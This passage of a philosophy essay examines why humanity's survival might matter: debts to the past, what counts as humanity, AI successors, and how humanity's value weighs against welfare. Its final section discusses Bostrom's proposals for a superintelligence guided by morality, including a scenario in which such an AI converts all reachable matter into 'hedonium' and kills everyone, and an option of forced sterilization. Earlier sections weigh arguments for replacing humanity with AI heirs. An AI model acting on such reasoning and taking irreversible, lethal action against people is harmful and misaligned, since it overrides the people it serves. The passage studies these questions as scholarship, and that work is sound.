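Humanity could also have unfinished business without owing it to anyone. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is sceptical about debts to past people, but thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off valuable cultural developments. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, whereas relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old. It would be a pity for humanity to end when so much more may be possible.

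Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's emphasis on preserving what people already value, which would allow culture to stand still forever. He also thinks that reasons of justice can't explain why humanity should continue. Feeding the hungry may be more important than sending another probe into space, but it isn't a reason for there to be people, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. Successors could presumably make the discovery too, so Knutzen's reason seems to favour humans only if it matters who finishes the work.

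Non-consequentialists disagree about whether letting humanity end could be wrong for reasons other than what we owe to persons. Finneron-Burns's contractualism counts only the claims of persons. Beard and Kaczmarek describe Frick as a contractualist too, but say that he undermines the restriction on impersonal reasons by letting the value of humanity count. Scanlon presented his theory as an account of what people owe to each other, and allowed that people have reason to respect other values too. Someone who followed him could say that taking Glover's drug wrongs nobody and still think there is a strong reason not to take it.

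Whether to call Frick's reason a duty is partly a verbal question, but whether people owe it to anyone to act on that reason affects whether they can be forced to. Courts can make people keep their contracts because the other party has a claim against them. If humanity's value gives people a reason to have children, but they don't owe it to anyone to do so, then nobody has a similar claim to enforce, and anyone who didn't want a child could reasonably reject a principle that forced her to have one. A contractualist who accepted Frick's reason could therefore urge people to keep humanity going but couldn't force them to.

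## What would have to survive for humanity to survive

Anyone who urges people to preserve humanity should be able to say what would have to survive. Philosophers who write about extinction often leave "humanity" undefined, and those who do define it disagree. The definition hardly matters if a giant asteroid is coming, because the impact would destroy humanity in every sense of the word. It matters much more if something comes after us. If artificial successors could carry on whatever makes humanity valuable, reasons to preserve humanity might not be reasons against replacing it.

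There are at least four things one might want to preserve:

- The biological species *Homo sapiens*.
- A chain of generations, each producing the next.
- A continuing body of culture and relationships, including languages, sciences, jokes and friendships.
- A set of capacities, such as reasoning, responding to moral considerations and making art.

These four currently exist together, so nobody has to choose between them. Philosophers imagine cases in which some exist without the others to find out which of them people care about.

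### Humans without humanity

Frick imagines people who hatch from eggs and, like mayflies, never meet their parents or learn anything from them. As Finneron-Burns notes, Frick accepts that the human species survives in this case, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If he is right, humanity's survival requires more than the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

The case is also a problem for the view that humanity is a set of capacities. The people who hatch could have brains exactly like ours, and they could reason, feel guilty and make up songs. But they would have no grandparents and no history. Nobody would ever sing last century's songs, and no science would be more than one lifetime old. So Frick's case mainly supports the third account, on which humanity is a continuing body of culture and relationships.

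Finneron-Burns adds three cases in which she thinks humanity has ended although some humans are still alive. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, leaving plenty of people but no art, science or complex language. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

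The virus is the most convincing of the three. If it struck tomorrow, nobody who had spent a career trying to prevent extinction would feel they had succeeded. In Last Man Standing, humanity seems doomed but not yet over, just as a language with two elderly speakers is dying but not dead.

Hell on Earth is the least convincing case. If the world government fell after fifty years and people's lives became good again, Finneron-Burns would apparently have to say that humanity had ended and then come back. It is more natural to say that humanity survived in a terrible state. She considers this alternative when she discusses Frick, who wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. He could mean that flourishing is part of what humanity is, or only that it makes humanity worth preserving. The second reading is better, because the people living under the tyranny still have a humanity to rescue.

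### Whether human bodies matter

If humanity were only a set of abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Some well-known writers on extinction accept this. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his remark that it needn't be a catastrophe if we changed so much that we no longer belonged to our species. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, says he means "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. He talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Finneron-Burns observes that these writers seem to be concerned about what humans have done or could do, and not about human extinction at all.

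She proposes instead that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". This excludes artificial intelligence and uploads (computer emulations of particular people's brains), however good their lives are. Her main reason for including bodies is the kinship we feel with our own kind.

Sauchelli isn't persuaded. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, he thinks kinship should guide serious choices, such as choices of policy, only if there is a sufficiently strong reason why it matters. This may ask too much, since people don't usually need a further reason to care about their sisters. But kinship doesn't depend only on bodies. Adoptive parents feel it towards children who share none of their recent ancestors, and most people don't feel much of it towards a stranger's kidney. Nobody knows whether people who grew up alongside conscious machines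 would feel kinship with them.

Finneron-Burns also concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This doesn't follow from her definition, which determines whether humanity has survived but not how bad it would be if it hadn't. If a bookshop closes and a library opens in the same building, the bookshop hasn't survived, but the street is better off than if the building were empty. Similarly, someone could agree with her that peaceful replacement is the end of humanity and still think it much better than the last generation case.

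She also points out that if we separate humanity from the individuals who make it up, what is good for humanity may be bad for people. For example, humanity might last longer if everyone now alive gave up travel and washing machines. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh actual human suffering.

### Whether a machine could be one of us

Sauchelli approaches the subject through the question "What am I?" According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while according to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. If machines keep an organism alive after it has permanently lost all memory and experience, the person is still there according to animalism, but not according to the psychological approach. The two views also differ on brain transplants. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, which supports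 the psychological approach.

He thinks people who worry about AI need an idea of "us" that is wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous machines. Suppose that environmental damage changes all our descendants so much that biologists rightly classify them as a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our culture and improve on our technology. Many writers on extinction wouldn't count this as our extinction. Hilary Greaves, for instance, says that if our successors had evolved into a distinct species, that wouldn't be a cause for concern in itself.

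An animalist can allow for this by saying that we are living organisms of any species suitably related to *Homo sapiens*. This excludes the machines. But suppose people could survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts, until only the upper parts of their brains were biological. They might later return to biological bodies. The animalist would have to call the change an extinction, because so little of the original organisms would remain. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and thinks these people should adopt the psychological approach.

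That approach, however, can include machines. Functionalists think that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If they are right, a machine with the right kind of consciousness and mental life could be one of us, perhaps one of our "exceptionally gifted brethren". Some other theories of the mind hold that consciousness requires living tissue, which would rule out ordinary computers. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, mainly because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

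Knowing what each person is doesn't settle what humanity is. Everyone born before 1900 has died, and humanity is still here, which counts against Sauchelli's treatment of "we" as simply the sum of you, me and everyone else. A newborn baby is obviously one of us, though she shares no memories with anyone alive and isn't the continuation of anyone's mind. She must be one of us because of either the kind of being she is or where she comes from.

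### Where she comes from

In a passage that Crocker quotes, Scheffler writes that for humanity to survive, there must continue to be, for a good long time, human beings who are "causally related in familiar ways" to those before and after them. It isn't enough for human beings to exist sometime in the future. But Scheffler says that no particular line of descent matters, including our own. Crocker agrees. He doesn't think he would care much less about people many centuries from now if he learned that none of them were his descendants.

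Bennett's preference for human life to continue, which Scheffler endorses, is also about descent. In the longer version that Crocker quotes, Bennett wants there to be animals descended from members of his species, rather than animals that fit some biological or psychological description. Strictly speaking, he would be satisfied with descendants who were no longer human, but not with aliens just like us.

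Crocker doubts that the links have to be familiar ones. He imagines scientists cloning humans from Egyptian mummies, or from the bones of some of the earliest *Homo sapiens*, found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The clones would be born far out of sequence, but Crocker sees no reason to love them any less. He thinks culture could skip generations too. If we knew that people would eventually recover and value what we had made, a gap of several generations wouldn't make us despair as people would in the infertile world.

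Crocker seems to be right. Suppose the last people in *The Children of Men* had a reliable machine that would grow new humans from frozen cells in a thousand years, and a library for those new humans to read. The chain of generations would break, but this would surely console most of the people who were distressed about humanity's end. They would probably be less consoled without the library.

An unbroken chain of descent isn't enough for humanity to survive either. Our ancestry goes back through earlier apes to fish, and at every step parents produced offspring in the usual way. Nobody thinks those fish have survived because we are here. If our descendants come to differ from us as much as we differ from fish, their descent from us won't show that humanity has survived. Scheffler avoids this result by requiring that the later generations be human beings, but then he needs an account of what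 makes them human that doesn't rest on descent alone.

(One could object that clones and aliens are too fanciful to bear on practical questions about future generations. Crocker grants that this is fair. But the objection is weaker when the question is whether to build successors, because people are seriously proposing to do that.)

### The traces people leave

Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* gives another reason to care less about the species. It suggests that the collective afterlife matters to people largely because it lets them partly survive their own deaths.

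Altshuler relies on Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. After you die, nobody will remember your experiences from the inside or carry out your intentions as you would have. But some people will remember you, and some will act on your advice or have thoughts that you influenced. A book or a recipe can continue your influence in this way, but only if someone reads it or cooks from it, so people need an audience that outlives them. Altshuler admits that many philosophers won't count this as survival. He thinks the wish for it could still explain our concern for the future, even if the wish is irrational.

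Altshuler concludes that we should care about the other species we endanger as well as the human afterlife. He thinks protecting rhinos from the remaining humans might become more urgent in the infertile world. The rhinos would go on having experiences that our actions had helped make possible, but they would be only a weak substitute for human successors because they couldn't respond to anything in particular about us.

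Altshuler doesn't discuss artificial successors, but his account seems to favour them over rhinos. A conscious machine that read a philosopher's books and argued with them would continue her influence about as well as a human reader would. So if people wanted a future mainly in order to leave traces, peaceful replacement by such machines would give them most of what they wanted. His account doesn't explain why someone who expects to leave no traces might still mind humanity ending, and he allows that there may be other reasons for valuing the collective afterlife.

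### Robots as a fallback

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose building successors in case humanity can't be saved. They would prefer humans to continue, because they think humanity has great value in itself. If nothing elsewhere in the universe is valuable, humanity's loss might even be the end of all value. But if a changing climate or incurable viruses were slowly making the earth uninhabitable for us, they think it would be better to pass on some of humanity's value than none.

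The robots are modelled on Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. In the novel, the mother of a seriously ill girl hopes that Klara can take her daughter's place. Some robots would each study one person's voice, habits, tastes and affections, and receive many of that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. Others could have an average human psychology with some selected traits. The robots could last indefinitely, but humans might program them to die eventually so that the robots would have to build new ones.

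Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are, and they accept that much of humanity's value would then be lost. They give two reasons to build them anyway. First, the robots could behave morally towards each other, which might give them some moral status even without inner motives. Second, they could try to restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

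There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everybody, so someone would have to choose which people and which traits to preserve. Lavazza and Vilaça don't trust ordinary politics to make this choice, because people's religions and interests are too different. They would have a machine-learning algorithm make it, and suggest that people could vote to rely on the algorithm. But the algorithm would need some standard for deciding which traits are worth keeping. If its designers trained it to favour kindness and nonviolence, for example, they would already have partly decided which traits to keep, and its recommendations could be no better than that decision.

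The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* first considers whether the proposal gives up too easily on preventing extinction. The money and effort might do more good if people spent them on prevention. The robots also couldn't be relied on if the threat were a superintelligent AI, which might interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop such an AI. The commentary answers that a network capable of this should also be able to stop the AI from killing us, in which case we wouldn't need successors. Still, it accepts that prevention might fail and that considering insurance is reasonable.

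Its main objection is that this insurance might not be worth having. Few of us would want to live extra decades as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became brilliant pianists or wrote a great novel that nobody would consciously read. Similarly, it is hard to see much value in a world where programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, keep improving at chess, science and everything else while no one experiences any of it.

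This objection seems right, and it applies to the capacities account too. People value that conscious beings understand and enjoy proofs and symphonies, not just that someone or something produces them. Crocker similarly thinks that whether AI could take over our culture in a way that mattered depends almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible.

But the objection doesn't refute the idea of restarting life. Seeds in a vault feel nothing, yet they are valuable because of what might grow from them. If unconscious robots eventually brought back conscious people and gave them our books, they would achieve much the same thing as the machine with the frozen cells. The robots' value for this purpose depends on their chance of success, which doesn't look high, since nobody has yet made life from chemicals.

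The commentary is more favourable to conscious successors. If they were also psychologically continuous with particular people, there could be a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappeared but its individual members lived on. Normally the reverse happens, and humanity goes on while all its members die. Someone who mainly feared death would presumably prefer the benign extinction, but someone who loved humanity as Bennett did might not.

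### For and against AI heirs

Some people see artificial successors as more than a fallback. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that replacing humans with machines could be desirable, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the same suggestion in 1994. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that if artificial beings would have significantly better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that they could have the resources.

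People can welcome such heirs without wanting to hasten humanity's end. Finneron-Burns describes a milder position for those who value only what humans can do. Since the species will almost certainly end someday, they could worry less about delaying its end and more about ensuring that science, art and flourishing continue afterwards.

The best case for AI heirs doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Our descendants ten thousand years from now may share hardly any of our values or customs, and it isn't obvious why they should count as "us" if a machine trained on our literature doesn't. People have often wrongly excluded others from moral concern because of how they looked or where they came from, and excluding a mind because it is made of silicon could be a similar mistake. People can also love those who aren't related to them. Someone who has known a wise, funny and compassionate machine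 for thirty years might be as happy to leave the world to it as to a grandchild.

Opponents, who sometimes call this view successionism, usually begin with partiality. Hardly anyone would agree to have their family sterilized so that kinder and cleverer strangers could take its place, even with proof that the strangers were better. Opponents argue that people may likewise prefer their own kind to continue without having to show that it is superior. Someone with this preference could still be glad if their descendants slowly became very different, provided that each generation was happy with the next, but object to a sudden replacement that produced the same kind of beings.

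Another argument against AI heirs is that people can't say everything they value. Suppose a designer offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that are greener, taller and more fragrant. You object that real trees grow, so the designer makes the plastic ones grow. You mention the insects, and the designer adds insects. You might reasonably suspect that your list will never be complete. If people can't list everything they value about a forest, they are even less likely to manage it for love or friendship. AI successors that had everything people listed could therefore still lack something important.

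The example is a little unfair, because nearly everyone dislikes plastic trees. Defenders of AI heirs could ask instead about a living forest with larger trees, more birds and no mosquitoes. Many people would welcome that forest somewhere, though they might not want it to replace every existing forest. The argument is stronger if one adds that replacing humanity couldn't be undone. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and if the successors turned out to feel nothing, no one would be left to notice the mistake. This is a strong reason to wait, but it wouldn't apply if people became sure that the successors were conscious and had everything we care about.

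People would then have to appeal to partiality toward humanity, or to the loss of humanity as the particular thing it is. Partiality seems to give humans a reason to want humanity to continue, but it is a weaker argument against people who are partial to the machines.

### The test cases

In the last generation case, humanity ends on all four accounts. They disagree about the other cases, including Frick's people who hatch from eggs and clones who appear after a long gap:

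| Does humanity survive? | Species | Chain of generations | Culture and relationships | Capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who hatch from eggs | Yes | Partly, since parents produce children but never meet them | No | Mostly |
| Clones after a long gap | Yes, after the gap | No | Only if they recover our culture | Yes, after the gap |
| Peaceful replacement | No | No, unless building a machine counts as producing a generation | Yes, if the successors take up our culture | Yes |
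| Gradual change | No, though it is unclear when it ends | Yes | Yes, if each generation passes it on | Yes, if the alterations spare them |

Peaceful replacement ends humanity on the species account, and on the chain account as Scheffler describes it. Humanity may survive on the other two accounts. On the culture account, the answer depends on how the successors arrive. If the last humans spent decades teaching them, arguing with them and becoming their friends, relationships as well as culture would continue. If the successors first woke up a century later and learned about us from an archive, they would know us more as scholars know the ancient Romans, whose literature has survived but whose friendships and family dinners have not.

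The chain account excludes machines but includes any descendants, however strange, unless one adds that they must be human. The culture account has a similar weakness. If each generation only has to pass on most of what it received, a culture could gradually change completely without ever ending. A villager from three thousand years ago would recognize little in a modern city. So someone who wants to preserve what is valuable in our culture needs to say which parts have to last.

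The views in the earlier sections therefore have different implications for peaceful replacement. Someone who loves humanity as a chain of human generations has a reason to regret it. Wallace, who loves humanity for its cultural meanings, may have much less to regret. Cohen's conservatism supports preserving existing valuable things, but these include a continuing culture as well as the species, and the culture might outlast the species.

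Frick's view depends most on which account is right. Conscious successors whom we had taught could have both the capacities he values and connections with earlier generations. He leaves open whether the existence of posthumans would count as humanity's survival. If it would, responding properly to humanity's final value would include being disposed to help them carry humanity on. His argument would then give people a reason to build successors in a world where births had stopped.

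## How much these reasons weigh against welfare

Someone who thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake still has to decide how bad a future they would accept to preserve it. Fanciullo thinks nobody can decide this in a principled way, and he takes that as a reason to prefer the welfare aggregation view. He admits that at first sight it is more attractive to say that humanity's continuation has value beyond the welfare of the people in it, and he discusses three versions of this idea: Frick's claim that humanity has final value, Scheffler's attachment-independent reason, and Kaczmarek and Beard's debts to the past.

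He compares extinction with three possible futures:

- All future lives are miserable, and there is no chance that they will ever improve.
- All future lives are barely not worth living.
- All future lives are barely worth living.

Extinction here means that births stop and the last generation dies out in about 2200, so the comparison doesn't involve early deaths. Extinction seems clearly better than the future of misery. It upsets people mainly because good lives would be lost, and in this case there are none to lose. Anyone who disagreed would have to say that humanity should go on even if everyone in every generation were wretched.

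Fanciullo expects his opponents to agree that extinction is also better than the second future and worse than the third. (Critical-level utilitarians might not agree about the third, because they count lives barely worth living against an outcome. He takes this as one of several reasons to reject their theories.) If his opponents prefer the second future to extinction, he can lower the level of welfare until they change their minds, and the rest of the argument works the same way.

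### One life at a time

Suppose the lives in the third future are made slightly worse, one at a time, until every life is barely not worth living. The series begins with a future that is better than extinction and ends with one that is worse, so at some point continuing humanity stops being better. On the welfare aggregation view, that point comes when the bad lives balance the good ones. If humanity's continuation has extra value, it should come later.

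Suppose, for illustration, that 100 more people will live if humanity continues, and that each of their lives is worth either +1 or −1. Suppose also that extinction counts as 0 and that humanity's continuation has an extra value of 10.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Total with the extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 49 | 51 | −2 | 8 |
| 45 | 55 | −10 | 0 |
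| 44 | 56 | −12 | −2 |
| 0 | 100 | −100 | −90 |

If b lives are bad, total welfare is 100 − 2b. Continuation is then worth 110 − 2b overall, which equals the value of extinction when b is 55.

Fanciullo's dilemma is about the step from 50 bad lives to 51. If his opponents say continuing is no longer better than extinction at 51, the extra value seems to be at most 2, the difference between one good life and one bad one. It would then matter only when the good and bad lives were exactly balanced. If they say continuing is still better at 51, they have to say where it stops being better. In the example it stops at 55, but only because the extra value is 10. An extra value of 20 would move the tie to 60, and nobody seems to have a good reason for choosing one figure over the other.

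He doesn't claim to have refuted his opponents, and he accepts that humanity may have an extra value of some definite size, though nobody knows how to determine it. But he thinks we should be suspicious of such a value when the welfare aggregation view gives a straightforward answer at every step and when it already focuses on what seems most important.

The half of the dilemma about 51 bad lives is weaker than it looks. Perhaps humanity's continuation has extra value only if people's lives go well enough, which Fanciullo thinks may be the most faithful reading of his opponents. Suppose the extra value is 10 if total welfare isn't negative, and zero otherwise. Continuing is then better than extinction with 50 bad lives and worse with 51, but it doesn't follow that the extra value is tiny. With 40 bad lives, total welfare is 20 and continuation is worth 30. Preventing extinction would then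 be worth a loss of 25 units to people now alive, which it wouldn't be without the extra value. We can't see this from the comparisons in the series, because continuing humanity never makes the present generation worse off in them.

The sudden drop in the conditional version is strange. When one life gets worse by 2 units, the value of continuing falls by 12, from 10 to −2. The extra value could instead fade gradually, say from 10 at 40 bad lives to nothing at 50, but starting the fade at 40 would be just as hard to justify.

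### Whether other values do any better

Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and somebody offers you paid work that day. You shouldn't break your promise for £10, though you probably could for £1 million. If the offer rises a pound at a time, taking the job becomes acceptable at some point, but nobody could justify putting that point at £4,316 rather than £4,317. Few people would conclude from this that promises don't matter, or that keeping one is worth about a pound.

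The welfare aggregation view needs weights like this too. If we add mild headaches, a minute at a time, to a life full of friendship and interesting work, the life will eventually not be worth living, but it is no easier to say which minute makes the difference. Fanciullo gets straightforward answers because he stipulates which lives are worth living and by how much. Anyone making a real decision about humanity's future would have to weigh the headaches against the friendships before adding up welfare.

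He could reply that his opponents have to do all this as well, plus weigh one more thing. That is true, and simplicity counts in favour of his view. But a theory that left out promises would also be simpler, and most people wouldn't leave them out merely because they are hard to weigh.

A better objection is that people know roughly how much promises matter but have very little idea how much humanity's survival matters apart from welfare. Everyone can name sums of money that are clearly too small to justify breaking a promise. Frick doesn't say how weighty his reason is, and the cases everyone agrees about, such as a future of endless misery, rule out only the most extreme answers.

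One could try to narrow the range with Glover's drug. In the invented figures used earlier, the drug destroyed 5 trillion units of future welfare, so the 8 billion people who took it would each have to gain 625 units to make up for the loss. Someone who cares only about total welfare should accept the drug for a gain of 650 each. If you would refuse 650 but accept 750, you value humanity's continuation at between 0.2 trillion and 1 trillion units on top of the future welfare. This gives a rough figure, but I wouldn't trust it very far, because nobody can really imagine a gain worth fifteen good lives.

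### Imprecise equality

Another reply to Fanciullo is that some comparisons have no exact answer. He borrows an example from Parfit, who asks whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Plausibly, neither was. But they weren't exactly equal either, because then one more good paper would have made Einstein the greater genius, and that seems wrong. Parfit calls this imprecise equality. With the extra paper, Einstein would have been a slightly greater genius than he actually was, but still neither greater nor lesser than Bach.

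Humanity's survival seems to be a different kind of good from the welfare of individual people, as physics is a different kind of achievement from music. So a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be imprecisely equal to extinction. For example, suppose the extra value is a range from 5 to 15 rather than exactly 10. Continuing is better than extinction only if it is better at every value in the range, and worse only if it is worse at every value. It is then better with up to 52 bad lives, worse with 58 or more, and imprecisely equal in between.

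Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, and finds it hard himself to rank such futures against extinction. But he replies that the same problem recurs later in the series, where it is unclear why continuing should become worse than extinction at 58 bad lives rather than at 57 or 70. The only principled stopping point he can think of is the very end of the series, where no good lives are left. But if 100 barely bad lives are worse than extinction, it is hard to believe that making one of them barely good would change this.

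He is right that the ends of a range need justifying as much as a single figure does, but they needn't be sharp. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, and nobody has to defend one. The point at which continuing humanity becomes worse than extinction may be vague in the same way. People who accept this can't give firm advice about the middle of the series, and will probably have to say that either choice is permissible there. That doesn't seem a serious problem, since these are the cases where most of us have no idea what to think.

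### Preserving humanity and adding value

Fanciullo treats humanity's final value as an amount of goodness added to the goodness of people's lives. His opponents mostly don't describe it as an added amount. Frick and Scheffler write about reasons to keep humanity going, and Kaczmarek and Beard write about a wrong done to people in the past. Mogensen likewise distinguishes people who want more flourishing lives from people who want to conserve something valuable that already exists.

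Nebel objects to treating all value as an amount. If goodness were a quantity like mass, replacing one thing with another equally good thing would lose nothing, just as replacing one 3-gram object with another loses no mass. He thinks people are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that this is a status they have, not a quantity we should try to increase. If humanity has a status of this kind, it is odd to ask how many bad lives its value could make up for.

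We can still sensibly ask how many bad lives we should accept to keep humanity going. Reasons can be stronger or weaker, so Fanciullo could restate his series in terms of them. He could ask whether, with 51 bad lives, the reason to preserve humanity is stronger than the reason not to create that many bad lives. His opponents would still need to answer. But he could no longer assume that whatever favours humanity stays equally strong throughout the series, because reasons can disappear as well as be outweighed. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday and she decides not to move, you no longer have any reason to turn up, even though nothing outweighs your promise.

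His argument also addresses only one of Scheffler's reasons, the one that doesn't depend on people's attachments. He explicitly sets aside the others, including love of humanity. So someone who loves humanity could accept his whole argument and still have a strong reason to want humanity to continue.

### When the reasons give out

Frick considers a future in which the lives of our nearer descendants wouldn't be worth living, and says that the reason to ensure humanity's survival "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled". If it is outweighed, people would be right to stop having children but would still have something to regret, as they might after breaking a promise in an emergency. Humanity's end would be no loss in this respect if the reason is cancelled. Frick doesn't choose between these, though his wish for humanity to survive in a flourishing state suggests that the reason depends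 partly on how people live.

His case is also milder than Fanciullo's, because people's lives might become good again later. But Frick thinks future people's happiness is no reason to create them, so he can't say that the happiness of many later generations would make up for a few terrible ones.

Scheffler wants the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", not merely to survive. People whose lives are all barely worth living probably aren't flourishing, so his reason may not support even the third of the futures described above. Suppose the reason applies only if at least 80 of the 100 lives are good. If 30 lives were bad, welfare alone would favour continuing, and if 51 were bad, nothing would. Scheffler would then agree with the welfare aggregation view about where continuing stops being better than extinction, but this wouldn't mean that his reason was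 worth only one life, because it would have stopped applying once more than 20 lives were bad.

Kaczmarek and Beard accept a lower standard. Future people must have lives worth living, or past sacrifices for their sake won't have been worthwhile.

Cohen's limit is different because it concerns replacing good things with better ones. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain that a large enough gain in value can outweigh his bias towards keeping existing good things, though we should still lament what we lose. They describe a family who could put down Jessie, their old arthritic dog, and get a livelier puppy. The children would have more fun with the puppy, but that isn't enough to justify the replacement. If Jessie were also blind, deaf and in pain, the family might be right to do it, but it would still be right for them to grieve.

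Pugh and colleagues think the strength of the bias depends partly on history. Most people would object to destroying Michelangelo's *David* to make a better sculpture. They would object much less if Michelangelo had only just finished a sculpture of Eve and wanted to destroy it and use the material for something better. This helps somewhat with the problem of weights, because humanity has a far longer past than any sculpture, whereas newly made successors would have almost none. It also helps with Bader's objection that a replacement would get the same bonus as soon as it existed, since the replacement would gain most of its bonus only as it acquired a history.

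### The sums for replacement

Whether humanity's extra value could protect it from replacement depends mainly on whether successors' happiness is a reason to create them. Suppose first that it is. If 100 humans would have good lives worth 1 each, and humanity's extra value is 10, the total is 110. But 111 successors with equally good lives would be worth 111. A larger extra value would only raise the number of successors needed to exceed humanity's total.

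In the earlier figures, humanity's next 100 billion lives were worth 5 trillion units, and the successors' lives were worth 6 trillion. Replacement would therefore be a loss overall only if humanity's continuation had an extra value of more than 1 trillion units, which is the welfare of 20 billion people with good lives. Anyone who would refuse Glover's drug even for 750 units per person ought to refuse this replacement too, since both offer a trillion units more than humanity's future welfare. If there were twice as many successors, their lives would be worth 12 trillion units, and the extra value would have to be more than 7 trillion, which exceeds the welfare of all the future humans.

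The extra value might grow as humanity lasts longer. This would fit Frick's view well, since he wants humanity's existence to be ongoing. If every 100 human lives added 10 units of extra value, replacement would be an improvement only if the successors' total welfare was more than 10% higher than ours, however long the future was. In the long run, this protects humanity more than a fixed amount would, but still not enough if successors are much happier than humans or easy to copy.

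A stronger view is that no amount of successors' happiness can outweigh humanity's survival, as long as humans flourish. The condition avoids having to preserve humanity in endless misery. But if the extra value has this kind of priority over all welfare, people now alive would have to give up almost everything except flourishing itself for a very slightly lower risk of extinction, which hardly anyone believes.

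The comparison changes if reasons of well-being are conditional on a person's existence, as Frick thinks. The happiness of successors is then no reason to create them, whether there would be 100 billion or 200 billion. Nebel's view has the same implication, since he denies that caring about people's good gives us reason to make more people. If the alternative to making successors is carrying on as we are, even a weak reason to preserve humanity could be enough to decide against making them.

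But this also applies to humans. If good lives are no reason to continue, they may not make up for bad ones either. In the example with 100 lives, only the extra value of 10 would then favour continuing, and each bad life would count 1 against it, so continuing would tie with extinction at 10 bad lives instead of 55. The case for continuing gets weaker as the future gets longer. If one life in twenty is bad, the first 200 people will include 10 with bad lives, enough to cancel a fixed extra value of 10. So someone who combines Frick's two arguments probably needs either an extra value that grows or an explanation of how one person's happiness can offset another's misery without being a reason to create anyone.

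Successors' welfare also still matters, because if either they or human children are going to follow us, Frick's Selection Requirement gives some reason to prefer the successors if they would be better off. If 100 billion humans would each have 50 units of welfare and 100 billion successors would each have 60, the differences might add up to a trillion units, which humanity's final value would have to outweigh.

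## Whether an AI built to do what is right would keep humanity going

So far people have weighed these reasons themselves, but they might one day hand that task to a machine. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers what goals to give an AI far more intelligent than any human and powerful enough to shape the whole future. Writing everything people value in computer code seems hopeless to him, so he considers goals that would leave the AI to work out the details. Two of these goals concern morality.

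Under his moral rightness proposal, the AI's goal is to do what is morally right, and it uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Under his moral permissibility proposal, the AI first excludes everything that it would be wrong for it to do. From the acts that are left, it takes one that humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" would prefer. This phrase comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and means roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. If the AI finds that there are no moral truths of the kind it needs, it shuts itself down. (Under moral rightness, it could also fall back on what people would want.)

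Bostrom worries about what either AI would do if hedonistic consequentialism were true, so that an act was permissible only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The permissibility proposal is no safer here, because only the best act would be permissible and the AI couldn't choose a different one to suit people's wishes.

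Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. That would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure. He admits that anyone who prefers this doesn't always put morality first, but thinks they can still give it great weight.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disputes this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the other galaxies would be the same either way, so they shouldn't affect how we judge the choice. In his example, the preserve holds 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. In his view, choosing the preserve would then be by far the most immoral act in history, and defending it by citing the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because billions of people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference.

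Häggström is right if hedonistic consequentialism is true. But someone who feels sure that keeping one galaxy for humanity would be acceptable has some reason to doubt that theory.

### What the two AIs would do under a different morality

If the true morality instead includes constraints against killing people or sterilizing them by force, neither AI would turn us into hedonium. Bostrom notes that if morality requires only that we respect a few basic constraints, the permissibility proposal may leave "ample room" for what people want.

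The proposals differ more than one might expect, though. Imagine that births are falling towards zero because few people want children, and that the AI has four options:

- It could make raising children much easier for anyone who wants to.
- It could leave things as they are.
- It could build flourishing successors and let humanity dwindle.
- It could sterilize everyone and then build the successors.

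The constraints exclude only forced sterilization. That leaves three permissible options, and the goal of doing what is right doesn't determine which one the AI should take. Its designers would have to add a rule for such cases. One natural rule is to take the permissible option that moral reasons favour most. If Frick is right that humanity has final value, that value would be a reason to help would-be parents, and the AI would have to weigh it against any reasons to make the successors.

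The permissibility AI wouldn't weigh these reasons. After ruling out forced sterilization, it would go by what people would want on reflection. It would help the parents if people would want humanity to continue, and build the successors if people would want to leave the world to them. Humanity's final value would affect its decision only if that value was enough to make it wrong to let humanity end, or if people would care about it on reflection.

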